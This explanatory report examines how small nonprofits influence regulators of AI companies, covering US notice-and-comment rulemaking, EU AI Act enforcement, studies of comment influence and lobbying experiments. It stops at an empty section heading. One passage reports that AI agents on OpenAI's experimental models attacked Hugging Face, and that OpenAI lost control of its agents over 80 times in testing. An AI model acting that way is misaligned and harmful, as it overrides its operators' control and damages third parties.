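# How much small civil society groups can shape regulatory outcomes for AI companies

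## Who decides about AI companies, and how outsiders can take part

Small civil society groups try to change what governments decide about artificial intelligence (AI) companies by writing to regulators, commenting on draft rules, filing complaints, arguing in court and helping legislators word laws. Here, "small civil society group" means a nonprofit outside government and industry with one to a few dozen staff, working alone or in a coalition. Some coalitions have long member lists. EyesOnOpenAI, which campaigns over the for-profit restructuring of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, brings together more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

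### The deciders

No single authority supervises AI companies in the United States. Federal agencies can write and enforce binding rules, but only within the powers Congress has granted them. Congress has not regulated AI, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). President Donald Trump has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections may change that.

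State attorneys general have filled part of the gap. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who usually both enforces consumer protection law and oversees charities. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes the case as being about deceptive practices and harms to Floridians. The same month a coalition of attorneys general, 42 of them according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), began to investigate the company.

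State and federal legislatures pass the statutes that agencies and attorneys general apply. Courts can rule on a question only when officials or private parties bring a case, and they review an agency's decision only when someone with the right to sue challenges it.

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person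 team*). National governments have moved more slowly. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, which was due in August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### Four kinds of decision

An outsider's rights depend heavily on the type of decision. A statute binds everyone within its scope. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), for example, has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. Through rulemaking, an agency writes a general rule that fills in the details of a statute for a whole class of companies. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety tests.

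Sometimes a company needs an official to approve a plan, or at least not object to it, before going ahead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware held that power over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. An enforcement case starts when an official suspects that a company has broken the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Approval reviews and enforcement cases are both "company-specific proceedings" because each concerns one named firm.

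### How a US agency writes a rule

Rulemaking is the part of this system that outsiders can enter most easily and that scholars have studied most. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure, known as notice and comment.

Agencies start work on a rule well before the public sees a draft. Congress may order an agency to act, or the agency may respond to an accident, a petition or a lawsuit, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Staff talk informally with interested organisations, and the agency may publish an "advance notice" that invites ideas. If the rule is significant, a White House office then reviews the draft. Some businesses also get an early look, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies must convene a small business review panel before they propose a rule with a major effect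 on small firms, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024). The Administrative Procedure Act gives advocacy groups no similar right. Wagner, Barnes and Peters argue in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) that considerable bargaining may take place during this early phase and again after the final rule, and that in both periods the Act does not require agencies to keep records of it or give groups equal access.

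Next the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give its terms or describe its subject. Anyone may then send written data, views or arguments, which go into the docket, the official file of the proceeding. According to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), the Act sets no minimum comment period, though a presidential order recommends at least 60 days. Agencies tend to allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for a complex rule. They can usually disregard late comments, which puts a group with no one free to watch for notices at a disadvantage.

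After the comment period, an agency must base its reasoning on the comments, scientific data, expert opinions and other facts in the record. It may not base its final rule on the number of comments for or against. In principle, then, a sound comment from a nonprofit with three employees counts as much as the same comment from a trade association.

After the deadline, the agency can abandon the proposal, adopt it or change it. A change that follows logically from issues already being discussed can go straight into the final rule, while a major change may need a supplemental proposal. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* requires the agency to publish a "concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose with the rule. In practice, this statement has grown longer, and agencies use it to explain the evidence, respond to the main criticisms and say why they rejected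 the alternatives. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and Congress can still vote to void it.

Opponents can also challenge the rule in court, where a judge may set it aside as arbitrary or capricious. The judge generally looks at the record the agency had before it. A comment may therefore be read both by the official writing the rule and, later, by a judge asking whether that official dealt with a serious objection.

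Much government action is exempt from this procedure. An agency can skip the comment period for good cause, such as an emergency, and for policy statements and guidance on how it interprets existing law. The Act also exempts government contracts, so a department can set the terms for buying an AI system without public comment unless another law requires it.

### Requests for information

Federal agencies often use requests for information to ask the public about AI without proposing a rule. The agency doesn't have to propose one later or respond to the replies. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists these requests alongside listening sessions and focus groups as optional ways to gather opinion (ACUS, 2024). They appeal to small groups because officials may not yet have settled on an approach. But if officials disregard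 a group's submission, there is usually no final rule to challenge in court.

The largest collection of federal comments on AI includes both kinds of docket. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) gathered 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at 10 agencies. Each docket had led to some government response, which could be a guidance document, white paper or report rather than a binding rule. The researchers set aside 10,452 comments as too short to hold much substance, about four-fifths of them from individuals. Removing duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files left 2,664. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group. At equal length, however, a civil society comment contained about 2.3 times as many citations as one from a business. This is some evidence that nonprofits can match businesses on documentation, though the study did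 not measure what agencies did with the comments.

In Europe, a "request for information" can instead be a demand on a company, with no opening for the public to comment. On August 24, 2026, the AI Office used its new enforcement powers to send its first formal requests of this kind to providers of general-purpose models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

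### What each form of participation obliges the decider to do

The forms of participation below are ordered by how much they oblige the decision-maker to do, from least to most. The effort estimates are rough.

| Form | Who may use it | Rough cost | Does the decider owe an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Anyone, at any time | Hours or days of staff time | No |
| Amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) | Anyone, though many courts require permission | Days or weeks of a lawyer's time | No; the judge may ignore it |
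| Complaint to a regulator | Usually anyone, though some channels exclude certain subjects | Days or weeks, mostly to gather evidence | Seldom more than an acknowledgement; EU authorities must take it into account |
| Comment on a proposed rule | Anyone, before the deadline | Hours for a short comment, weeks for a technical one | Partly: the agency must consider it and respond to significant points |
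| Petition for a rule | Any "interested person" | Weeks of legal and technical drafting | Yes: a decision within a reasonable time, with brief reasons for a refusal |
| Intervention (joining someone else's case as a party) | Those with a sufficient stake, often only with permission | Lawyers for as long as the case lasts | Yes: a ruling on the request to join and, if it succeeds, a hearing as a party |
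| Lawsuit | Those with standing, the legal right to bring that claim | Lawyers for months or years | Yes: a ruling, even if only a dismissal |

Apart from a lawsuit, a petition places the firmest duty on an agency. Petitioners can ask the agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, or to reconsider guidance documents that were never opened for public comment. The Congressional Research Service, in *Petitions for Rulemaking*, judges that a petition is likely to cost less than a lawsuit. A petition can also lead to a lawsuit. In 1999 a group of petitioners asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that its reasons were invalid. The EPA then had to decide the question on its merits or properly explain why it would not, but eight years after the petition it still did not have to issue a rule.

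Most petitioners can expect less. Courts review refusals only within narrow limits, as ACUS's *Petitions for Rulemaking* notes, and some petitions never get a decision. PEER's *EPA Is Graveyard for Rulemaking Petitions* reported that one branch of the EPA had fully addressed fewer than 5% of the petitions it received over 30 years. PEER is an advocacy group with a grievance against the agency, but the figure comes from internal EPA documents.

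Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* (2024), any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to issue a ruling. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which AI safety groups would most want covered. Those articles contain the main duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, including models that pose systemic risks. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, a separate channel accepts complaints about these articles from "downstream providers", businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, and they must explain why they qualify. Insiders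 can use a whistleblower tool, but a nonprofit with neither a product nor an inside source can only send a letter.

A lawsuit forces some response even to a demand that officials and companies would otherwise ignore. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the Alliance for Secure AI and the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI arm of SpaceX, from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the case as a landmark. A judge will have to deal with the case, but may do so without deciding whether the models are too dangerous to build.

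### Why cases about one company are harder to enter

The duty to invite public comments applies to rules. When a federal agency holds a formal hearing about a particular party, Justia's *Section 554* requires it to notify the persons entitled to notice, who do not automatically include the general public. The federal Act does not cover state attorneys general. Everyone a rule might affect gets a say because a rule resembles legislation, whereas a case about one firm depends on what that firm did or plans to do, and fairness requires above all that the firm can respond. Some decisions about particular parties do require a comment period, for example court approval of a settlement in a government antitrust suit, under federal law, and many environmental permits.

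Investigators also have reasons to keep quiet, because publicity could expose trade secrets, warn a suspect or harm a company that has done nothing wrong. The public learned of the 42-state investigation of OpenAI from the Wall Street Journal, which relied on "people familiar with the matter" (quoted in Goddard, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, 2026). The subpoena covered subjects from advertising to the treatment of minors, but a group with useful evidence on any of them would have had no docket to submit it to.

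Even the investigator may lack facts. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, the company had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders could read that figure only after the state had decided to sue.

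All this limits how far the research on public comments applies to AI companies. Much of that research compares proposed rules with final ones to see whether comments account for the changes, but an attorney general's review usually has no published draft to compare. The incentives also differ, because an agency that ignores a serious comment risks losing its rule in court, while an attorney general faces no such risk for ignoring a letter. Findings about what officials consider useful probably apply better. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and there is little reason to think a state's lawyers would disagree.

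Small groups struggle to get such material when the file is closed, but other people's lawsuits can help. In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, relying on evidence that had just come out at the Musk v. Altman trial.

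## What counts as influence, and how it is measured

Suppose California's attorney general reopened his agreement with OpenAI, as the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked. The coalition would have influenced him only if he would otherwise have left the agreement alone. That would be hard to tell, because the evidence it relied on came out at a trial, where his own lawyers could have found it.

Influence here means a change in the outcome that would not have happened without the group. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) likewise treats influence as a causal link between what an actor wants and what happens. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the group had stayed silent, so researchers and campaigners tend to count things they can see.

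Participation is the easiest sign of influence to count, but it is the weakest evidence. Access is stronger evidence, though a meeting may change nothing. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its members who had donated to campaigns. Donations helped people get meetings, but the experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed policy. A citation shows that an official noticed a comment, perhaps only to reject it.

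Preference attainment is the match between what a group asked for and what officials decided, whatever the cause. *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni, 2026) reports that scholars have used dozens of definitions of influence but have recently converged on studying it through preference attainment. The measure's appeal is that anyone can calculate it from public documents. Some researchers prefer to call it "lobbying success", since a group can get everything it wanted without having contributed to the decision.

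### The main measures and their errors

Researchers traditionally measure influence by reading the documents, listing each group's requests, comparing the draft with the final text and marking each request as granted or refused. Groups can distort the score by asking for more than they expect to get. A simple count also treats every request as equally important, so a group that wins 20% of its requests looks weak even if those were the only ones it cared about.

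*Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) shows that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers consider the "reversion point", meaning what would apply if officials decided nothing. A group that wanted a stricter rule than the agency adopted may seem to have lost, but the adopted rule may still be much closer to its position than no rule at all.

Software can make the comparison faster. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas ran a plagiarism detector on 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups sent to US federal agencies between 2000 and 2016. The program looked for phrases of at least six words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule. Each comment's score was the total number of words in those phrases. Scores ranged from 0 to 6,286 and averaged 176. Long comments have more chances to match, and a comment that quotes the draft will match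 any quoted passage the agency keeps. Dwidar and Thomas collected data on both problems so they could adjust for them. The method also misses cases where a group persuades an agency to delete a clause, because no words remain to match.

Language models can recognise a borrowed idea even when it has been reworded. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, applied them to a collection of 42.3 million comments to federal agencies. Agencies adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments the researchers matched to modified provisions, and from 26% of those matched to newly added ones. Both rates exclude provisions that agencies kept unchanged, which outnumbered the modified ones by more than six to one, so they are not the odds for an average comment. Software also struggles to judge whether a change matters. When Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, checked their text-similarity results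 by hand for a set of EPA rules, the method could not reliably separate editorial changes from substantive ones.

Citations in the final rule can overstate or understate the influence of comments. Fan and Yao describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of citations to comments came with no responsive change in the text. Agencies have a legal reason to discuss comments they reject. They also answer many comments without naming them, often with a phrase such as "many commenters argued". In a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, the Federal Communications Commission, unusually, cited individual comments by number, yet Spangher and colleagues found about nine times more responses than the citations showed.

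If a company's share price moves sharply when an agency announces a decision, the change suggests how much money investors think the decision is worth. Judge-Lord gives an example in *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking*. In 2016 the US Bureau of Prisons said it would need fewer contracts with prison companies, and the industry lost half its stock value. Six months later a new administration announced a reversal, and the stocks rose by 130%. Such movements show that a decision mattered to investors, but not who persuaded the agency. They also don't reflect anything investors already expected. The method can't be applied to the attorneys general's 2025 review of OpenAI's restructuring, because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares at the time.

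Researchers can also ask the people involved, who may know about undocumented calls and meetings. But groups may exaggerate their influence to please members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials tend to say that nobody swayed them. Dür notes that in European trade policy, business lobbyists complained about the power of nonprofits, which themselves complained that business had all the influence.

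The choice of measure can reverse a finding. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared three measures using official consultation documents and a survey of 312 participants in Swiss energy policy. Participants with larger political budgets were rated as more influential, both by themselves and by others, but they got less of what they asked for.

Process tracing reconstructs a decision step by step from documents, press reports and interviews. It suits a single case, such as an attorney general's review, because a researcher who knows the case well can weigh several explanations. Its main weakness is that evidence may be missing. If a crucial conversation left no record, the researcher may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. Dür expects process tracing to understate influence and preference attainment to overstate it, so he recommends combining the two methods where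 possible.

### How a group can win without influencing anyone

A group with money for one campaign will sensibly pick one it can win, so its success rate may reflect good judgement in choosing campaigns rather than power to change minds. The same problem appears in Fan and Yao's data, where the EPA revised 69% of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rulemaking, however, the gap was smaller and could not be reliably distinguished from zero. Some of the apparent effect of commenting may therefore come from which rules attract comments.

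Officials may also have already planned the change. Most of the revisions in Fan and Yao's study were to requirements that no commenter had addressed, so something other than public comments must often have prompted them.

Stronger allies are another possible cause. Judge-Lord finds that lobbying coalitions are more likely to get the policy they want when members of Congress support them. The legislators' support may have helped the coalitions win, or the legislators may have backed coalitions that were going to win anyway. A group with a popular cause may also get credit for a decision that officials made to please voters.

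Private lobbying is even harder to rule out as the cause of a regulatory change. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* reports a survey of registered lobbyists in ten US states, in which 90% of respondents said they had lobbied legislators in social settings, such as bars and restaurants. Only about 5% of the lobbyists contacted replied, but disclosure records may well miss this kind of lobbying. A nonprofit could therefore sincerely claim credit for a change that someone else had won through private lobbying.

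### Influence that leaves no visible change

Sometimes a group's greatest success is preventing officials from making a bad proposal. For example, an agency might consider exempting some AI developers from a rule, then drop the idea because a nonprofit would probably sue. The published draft would never mention the exemption, so comparing it with the final rule would not reveal the nonprofit's influence. Political scientists call the power to keep matters off the agenda the "second face of power". A group can also have influence while appearing to lose, if its opponents would have won much more without it.

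Large organisations probably benefit at least as much as small ones when officials anticipate what groups want. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Leaders of larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they did little lobbying. Officials may have anticipated their wishes, or may have wanted the same things.

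Invisible influence is also easy to claim. A nonprofit that says it prevented a bad rule needs some evidence that officials were considering one, such as an early draft, an internal email or testimony from someone who was in the meetings.

### A worked example

A hypothetical coalition asks for ten changes to a draft rule and gets six, so its preference attainment is 60%. Internal documents later show that officials had planned three of the six before the coalition contacted them, and that a powerful senator had also demanded two of the others. The coalition can therefore claim credit for at most one change, or 10% of its requests, and a private phone call from somebody else might explain even that one.

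The two changes that the senator also wanted are harder to judge. If the senator's demand would have been enough but the coalition's would not, the coalition made no difference to them. If the agency gave way only because both pressed for the changes, the coalition was necessary, and it could have influenced three changes, sharing the credit for two. If either would have been enough alone, removing just one would change nothing, so neither would get any credit under a strict counterfactual test.

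The count could also be too low. The coalition's scrutiny may have kept officials from adding a loophole, and that success would not appear among the ten requests.

### What randomised experiments have found

A randomised experiment avoids many of these problems. Researchers choose at random which officials a group will contact. The two sets of officials should then differ only by chance before the contact, so the uncontacted officials show roughly what would have happened without the group.

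Political scientist Daniel Bergan ran such a trial with a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for campaigners, he randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition directed its supporters' emails to only one group. The emails had a significant positive effect on two pivotal votes. *Writing Your Representatives* puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails per legislator. So few emails could plausibly have this effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from few of them.

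Bergan and Richard Cole then tested phone calls in Michigan, where an advocacy group was supporting an anti-bullying bill. They assigned 148 legislators to receive either no calls from the campaign or 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. Being called raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points, and extra calls did not add to the effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. Still, each of these trials covered a single bill in one state.

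*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the setting of a lobbying meeting changes its effect. A lobbying firm randomly divided California's state legislators into three groups. It asked one group for meetings in their offices, invited another to meet at a restaurant and left the third alone. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a state policy and post that support on social media. In their Good Authority article, the researchers say that support was over 25 percentage points higher among socially lobbied legislators than in either of the other groups. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) gives the effect as 12 points. The figures may differ because not everyone accepted the invitation, and one figure may count all the legislators invited while the other counts only those who met the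 lobbyist.

Camp and colleagues' own four experiments, in two other state legislatures, found no significant effect from lobbyists. One closely resembles the work of a small civil society group. A disabled veteran who had once interned at the legislature briefed members in person about veterans' bills, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. They publicly backed the bills 13.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% in the control group. When a legislative staff member provided the same information, support was 26.7%. But the staff member had by chance been assigned more popular bills, and after adjusting for this, the advantage shrank to 4 points, which could easily be chance.

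In the other three experiments, professional lobbyists sent information about college funding to around 100 to 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support. Hardly anyone did, with or without the information. All four experiments took place after the bills' content was largely settled, so they do not test whether expertise helps during drafting.

Constituents' messages and restaurant meetings produced the positive results, while policy briefings from advocates achieved little. A small group with supporters in the right districts may therefore do better by mobilising them than by sending legislators another policy paper, at least after a bill has been written.

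### Why the trials say little about agencies and courts

Dozens or hundreds of legislators vote on the same bill, so researchers can contact some of them and compare their votes with those of the rest. An agency usually issues one rule, and a court one judgment, which leaves researchers nothing comparable to measure against. A group could randomly choose which of many draft rules to comment on, but few small groups comment on enough rules for that to work.

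Officials also decide for different reasons. Legislators need votes, and a call from a constituent is evidence of how people might vote. Agency staff are not elected and must justify a rule from the record. Judges must decide on law and evidence, and lobbying them privately would be improper. Many state attorneys general are elected, so constituents may matter more to them, but each state has only one.

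Even for legislatures, the trials measured individual votes or public statements rather than legislative outcomes. A 12-point rise in support may change the result of a close vote but not a lopsided one. The trials also tested only short campaigns or one or two approaches from a lobbyist, so they didn't measure what years of contact might achieve.

### An attribution test for case studies

For a single decision about an AI company, the best available substitute is to check four things:

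1. **Timing.** Did the group make its request before officials settled on the change? An earlier draft or memo containing the same idea counts heavily against the group's claim. An early request is necessary for influence but proves little by itself.
2. **Specificity.** Did officials adopt something distinctive? Many people might ask for "stronger oversight". If one group asks for a report to a particular office every 90 days and the decision requires exactly that, coincidence is less likely.
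3. **The decider's own account.** Do official reasons, testimony or internal messages credit the group? Records from the time are usually better evidence than later praise. Dür describes a method that compares the group's account with those of other key players and then with the researcher's own reconstruction.
4. **Rival causes.** Who else wanted the change, and could they have obtained it alone? The researcher should look for existing plans, powerful allies, public pressure and private lobbying. If one of these would probably have produced the same decision, the most the group can claim is that it may have helped.

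## When public comments change a rule

Comments on proposed rules suit this kind of test well because the draft rule, the commenters' requests and the agency's reply all go into a public docket. The agency's duty to reply also gives a small group unusual leverage over the agency.

### The duty to answer

The text of the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments but not to reply to them. Judges added that requirement, as Levin explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (2025). Since the 1970s they have held that a rule is arbitrary if the agency leaves important objections unanswered, because it has not reasoned properly. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further and treated the reply as a requirement of the Act itself, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". The remark was an aside in a case about another question, but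 lower courts have relied on it since, and Levin doubts that a majority of the justices would abandon it.

Agency staff sort the comments by theme and publish replies to the main points with the final rule. If a judge later finds that the agency didn't answer a serious objection, the judge can block the rule or send it back. The agency may then adopt the same rule with a better explanation, because it must answer serious objections but doesn't have to agree with them.

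Courts do not expect agencies to reply to every comment. They commonly test whether a comment is relevant and whether accepting its point would require the agency to change the rule. Judges have excused agencies for not answering comments that were obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document.

Courts can disagree about whether an agency must answer a comment, as they did over one nonprofit's comment to the US Treasury. The Treasury had proposed a regulation on tax deductions for landowners who permanently give up the right to develop their land. One provision dealt with the proceeds if the land later had to be sold. The nonprofit, a New York conservancy, warned that this provision might discourage donors. In 2021 one federal appeals court held that the Treasury's reply had been too cursory. In 2022 another held that no reply was needed, because the conservancy had expressed general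 concerns and "left Treasury to guess" how they related to the provision. The second court might have ruled differently if the conservancy had explained the connection in a few more sentences.

Those cases also show that the party that sues does not have to be the one that commented. The challengers, a taxpayer and a land company, both relied on the conservancy's letter. A group that cannot afford a lawsuit can therefore put an argument on file for someone else to use.

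### Ohio v. EPA

The best-known recent example is *Ohio v. EPA*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2024. The Clean Air Act requires states to limit pollution that harms the states downwind of them. If a state's plan falls short, the EPA must impose a federal one. The agency proposed a single plan for 23 states, but legal disputes over its rejection of some states' own plans would have left the federal plan covering only 12. Industry commenters had objected that a plan covering fewer states would no longer be cost-effective.

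The Court voted five to four to halt the plan while the litigation continued. The majority thought the challengers would probably win because the EPA had not given a reasoned reply to the objection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that only one comment in a huge file had raised the point, and that the comment was ambiguous at best. She also thought the omission had probably made no difference to the EPA's decision. Levin notes that critics see the case as an example of courts using a minor gap in an agency's explanation to block a needed rule.

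If Barrett read the record correctly, a single unclear comment helped stop a major federal regulation. That is encouraging for a group with few staff, but the comment mattered only because the plan's opponents had the lawyers to take the case to the Supreme Court.

An agency's duty to answer comments is also more useful to people who want to block a rule than to people who want to strengthen it, because a court can stop a rule but will seldom write a stricter one. If an AI safety group asked for tougher reporting duties, the agency ignored the request and a judge threw out the rule, companies would have no reporting duties until the agency tried again. Some companies might prefer that.

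To repeal a rule, an agency must go through the same procedure it used to adopt it, as Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) point out in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*. If a group successfully challenges the repeal, the old protection stays in force. For now this is of limited use to AI safety groups, because there are few binding federal rules on AI to defend.

### Which comments carry weight

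New data gives an agency the most obvious reason to reconsider a rule. The former EPA regulators mentioned earlier valued it, and ignoring it is risky. An agency has to justify its rule from the record, so if a comment includes a figure that contradicts the agency's estimate, the justification is visibly incomplete unless the agency explains why it prefers its own figure.

*When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, looked at rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied to objections about a rule's legal basis in much more detail than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy as a result. Legal objections seem useful mainly for warning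 the agency and preserving the argument for a judge, and are unlikely to persuade the officials who wrote the rule.

Commenters seldom threaten regulators, even when a lot of money is at stake. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments on 30 rules from six financial regulators and classed 80% as purely informational. Threats to go to court or to Congress were rare, and richer organisations made them no more often than poorer ones. Organisations that sued had almost always commented first, and those comments had included a legal threat, but very few threats led to a lawsuit. Courts may defer more to financial regulators than to other agencies, so threats could be more common elsewhere.

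Replacement text helps because it shows exactly what the agency would have to change, which is part of the legal test for a significant comment, and because it saves the staff work. The legal scholar Daniel Deacon, whose argument Levin summarises, thinks the reasons for requiring an agency to respond are especially strong when a commenter has proposed a specific alternative. Direct evidence that supplying replacement text works is limited. The Mercatus result on clarifications is consistent with it, but clarifications may succeed because the agency gives up nothing by making them.

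Agencies appear to give little weight to how many people are for or against a provision. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 62% of the requirements that at least one commenter had opposed and 68% of those that at least one had supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If officials were counting comments for and against, they should have revised the opposed requirements more often than the supported ones.

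### How often comments change rules

Researchers have disagreed for decades about when public comments change a rule, partly because they measure different things. Marissa Golden's 1998 study of whose voices agencies hear is one of the earliest. Libgober and Rashin cite it among the work showing that comments frequently change regulations, while Tran and colleagues list it among early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence. Later studies with more data have found more evidence of such influence.

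Love found that about two-thirds of citations to comments in federal rules from 2017 to 2023 came with no change to the binding text. Requiring agencies to answer comments may therefore produce many more answers than changes. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to make their rules easier to defend in court while keeping control of the policy. They often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

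The number of a group's requests that appear in a final rule does not measure its influence, because agencies rewrite so much of what they propose anyway. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* counts the clauses that tell someone what they must or may not do. Because only a third of those clauses survive, almost any group that sends a long list of requests will see at least one of them met.

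Comments may also affect the evidence an agency uses. *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking* (Desmarais, Hird and Costa, 2019) used text similarity to test whether the EPA changed the research it cited in its impact analysis of one major air pollution rule to match what commenters had sent. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect, which suggests that good references get more attention when powerful commenters send them. However, the study covered only one rule, so it cannot establish how agencies usually behave, and the EPA could have found some of the same papers on its own.

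Fan and Yao studied 116 EPA requirements that had each drawn five or more commenters and that the agency had then changed. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the requirements that received only editorial changes, compared with 57% of those that changed in substance. This may reflect which rules organisations choose to comment on more than how the EPA treats organisations, since the pattern was not clear within individual rules. The researchers also had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. They conclude that the main inequality arises before the agency responds, in who has the resources to find and contest the requirements that matter.

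### Why comments often come too late

The strongest evidence on timing comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required regulators to write hundreds of rules. The Federal Reserve published unusually complete logs of its staff's meetings with outsiders. For *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, Libgober (2020) collected 904 of these logs and matched 770 to particular rules. He then found exactly when the Federal Reserve had announced 52 proposed and 37 final rules, and tracked the share prices of companies that had met its staff or sent comments.

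In the minutes and hours after a proposal was announced, companies that had met the staff beforehand gained tens of billions of dollars in market value beyond what normal price movements would explain. They also did better than their most similar competitors that had not met the staff. Companies that had commented gained when the final rule came out, but similar competitors that had not commented gained almost as much.

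Libgober is cautious about whether the meetings caused the gains. Companies that seek meetings are richer and more legally sophisticated, and matching them with similar competitors may not remove every difference.

Libgober's finding on comments is less discouraging for nonprofits than it looks. His comparison between competitors detects only an advantage for one company over another, while nonprofits usually want changes that apply to a whole industry. If a bank's comment persuades the Federal Reserve to delay a rule for everyone, its silent rivals benefit too, and the comparison shows no effect. When Libgober compared the requests in comments with the final rules, he found that concessions were common and that share prices tended to rise with them.

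The rule on debit card fees shows what a comment period can and cannot change. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to make sure that the fees banks earned on debit card payments were reasonable. The Fed could do this in several ways, such as setting standards for the card networks to apply themselves. Merchants and consumer groups wanted a cap as close to zero as possible. In September and October 2010, the Fed's staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs, then proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction, the median cost in the survey.

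Several of the central bank's governors were uneasy about setting prices. The proposal drew 11,000 comments and hearings in Congress, and a bill to repeal the underlying law nearly passed the Senate. Opponents did not get the cap removed, but they got it raised by three-quarters in the final rule, to about 21 cents, the cost at the 80th percentile of the same survey.

By then the staff had spent months on a price cap and had data to defend it. They had started work on it before the detailed policy papers arrived in November, so even the consumer groups whose preferred form of regulation survived cannot simply claim the credit. Libgober argues that this is typical. Officials have the most freedom early on, and those who use it are usually department heads or their deputies, who attend meetings. Comments arrive later and often go first to junior lawyers, who summarise them. Team leaders cannot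 read all the comments when they run to thousands of pages.

Officials are easier to persuade before they propose a rule, but they have to respond only to comments filed after the proposal, when they have already made many of the decisions. A small group with enough staff for only one serious effort will therefore probably have more effect on the rule's design if it sends its analysis early. It can still file a shorter comment later to preserve its main objection for a court.

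### Mass comment campaigns

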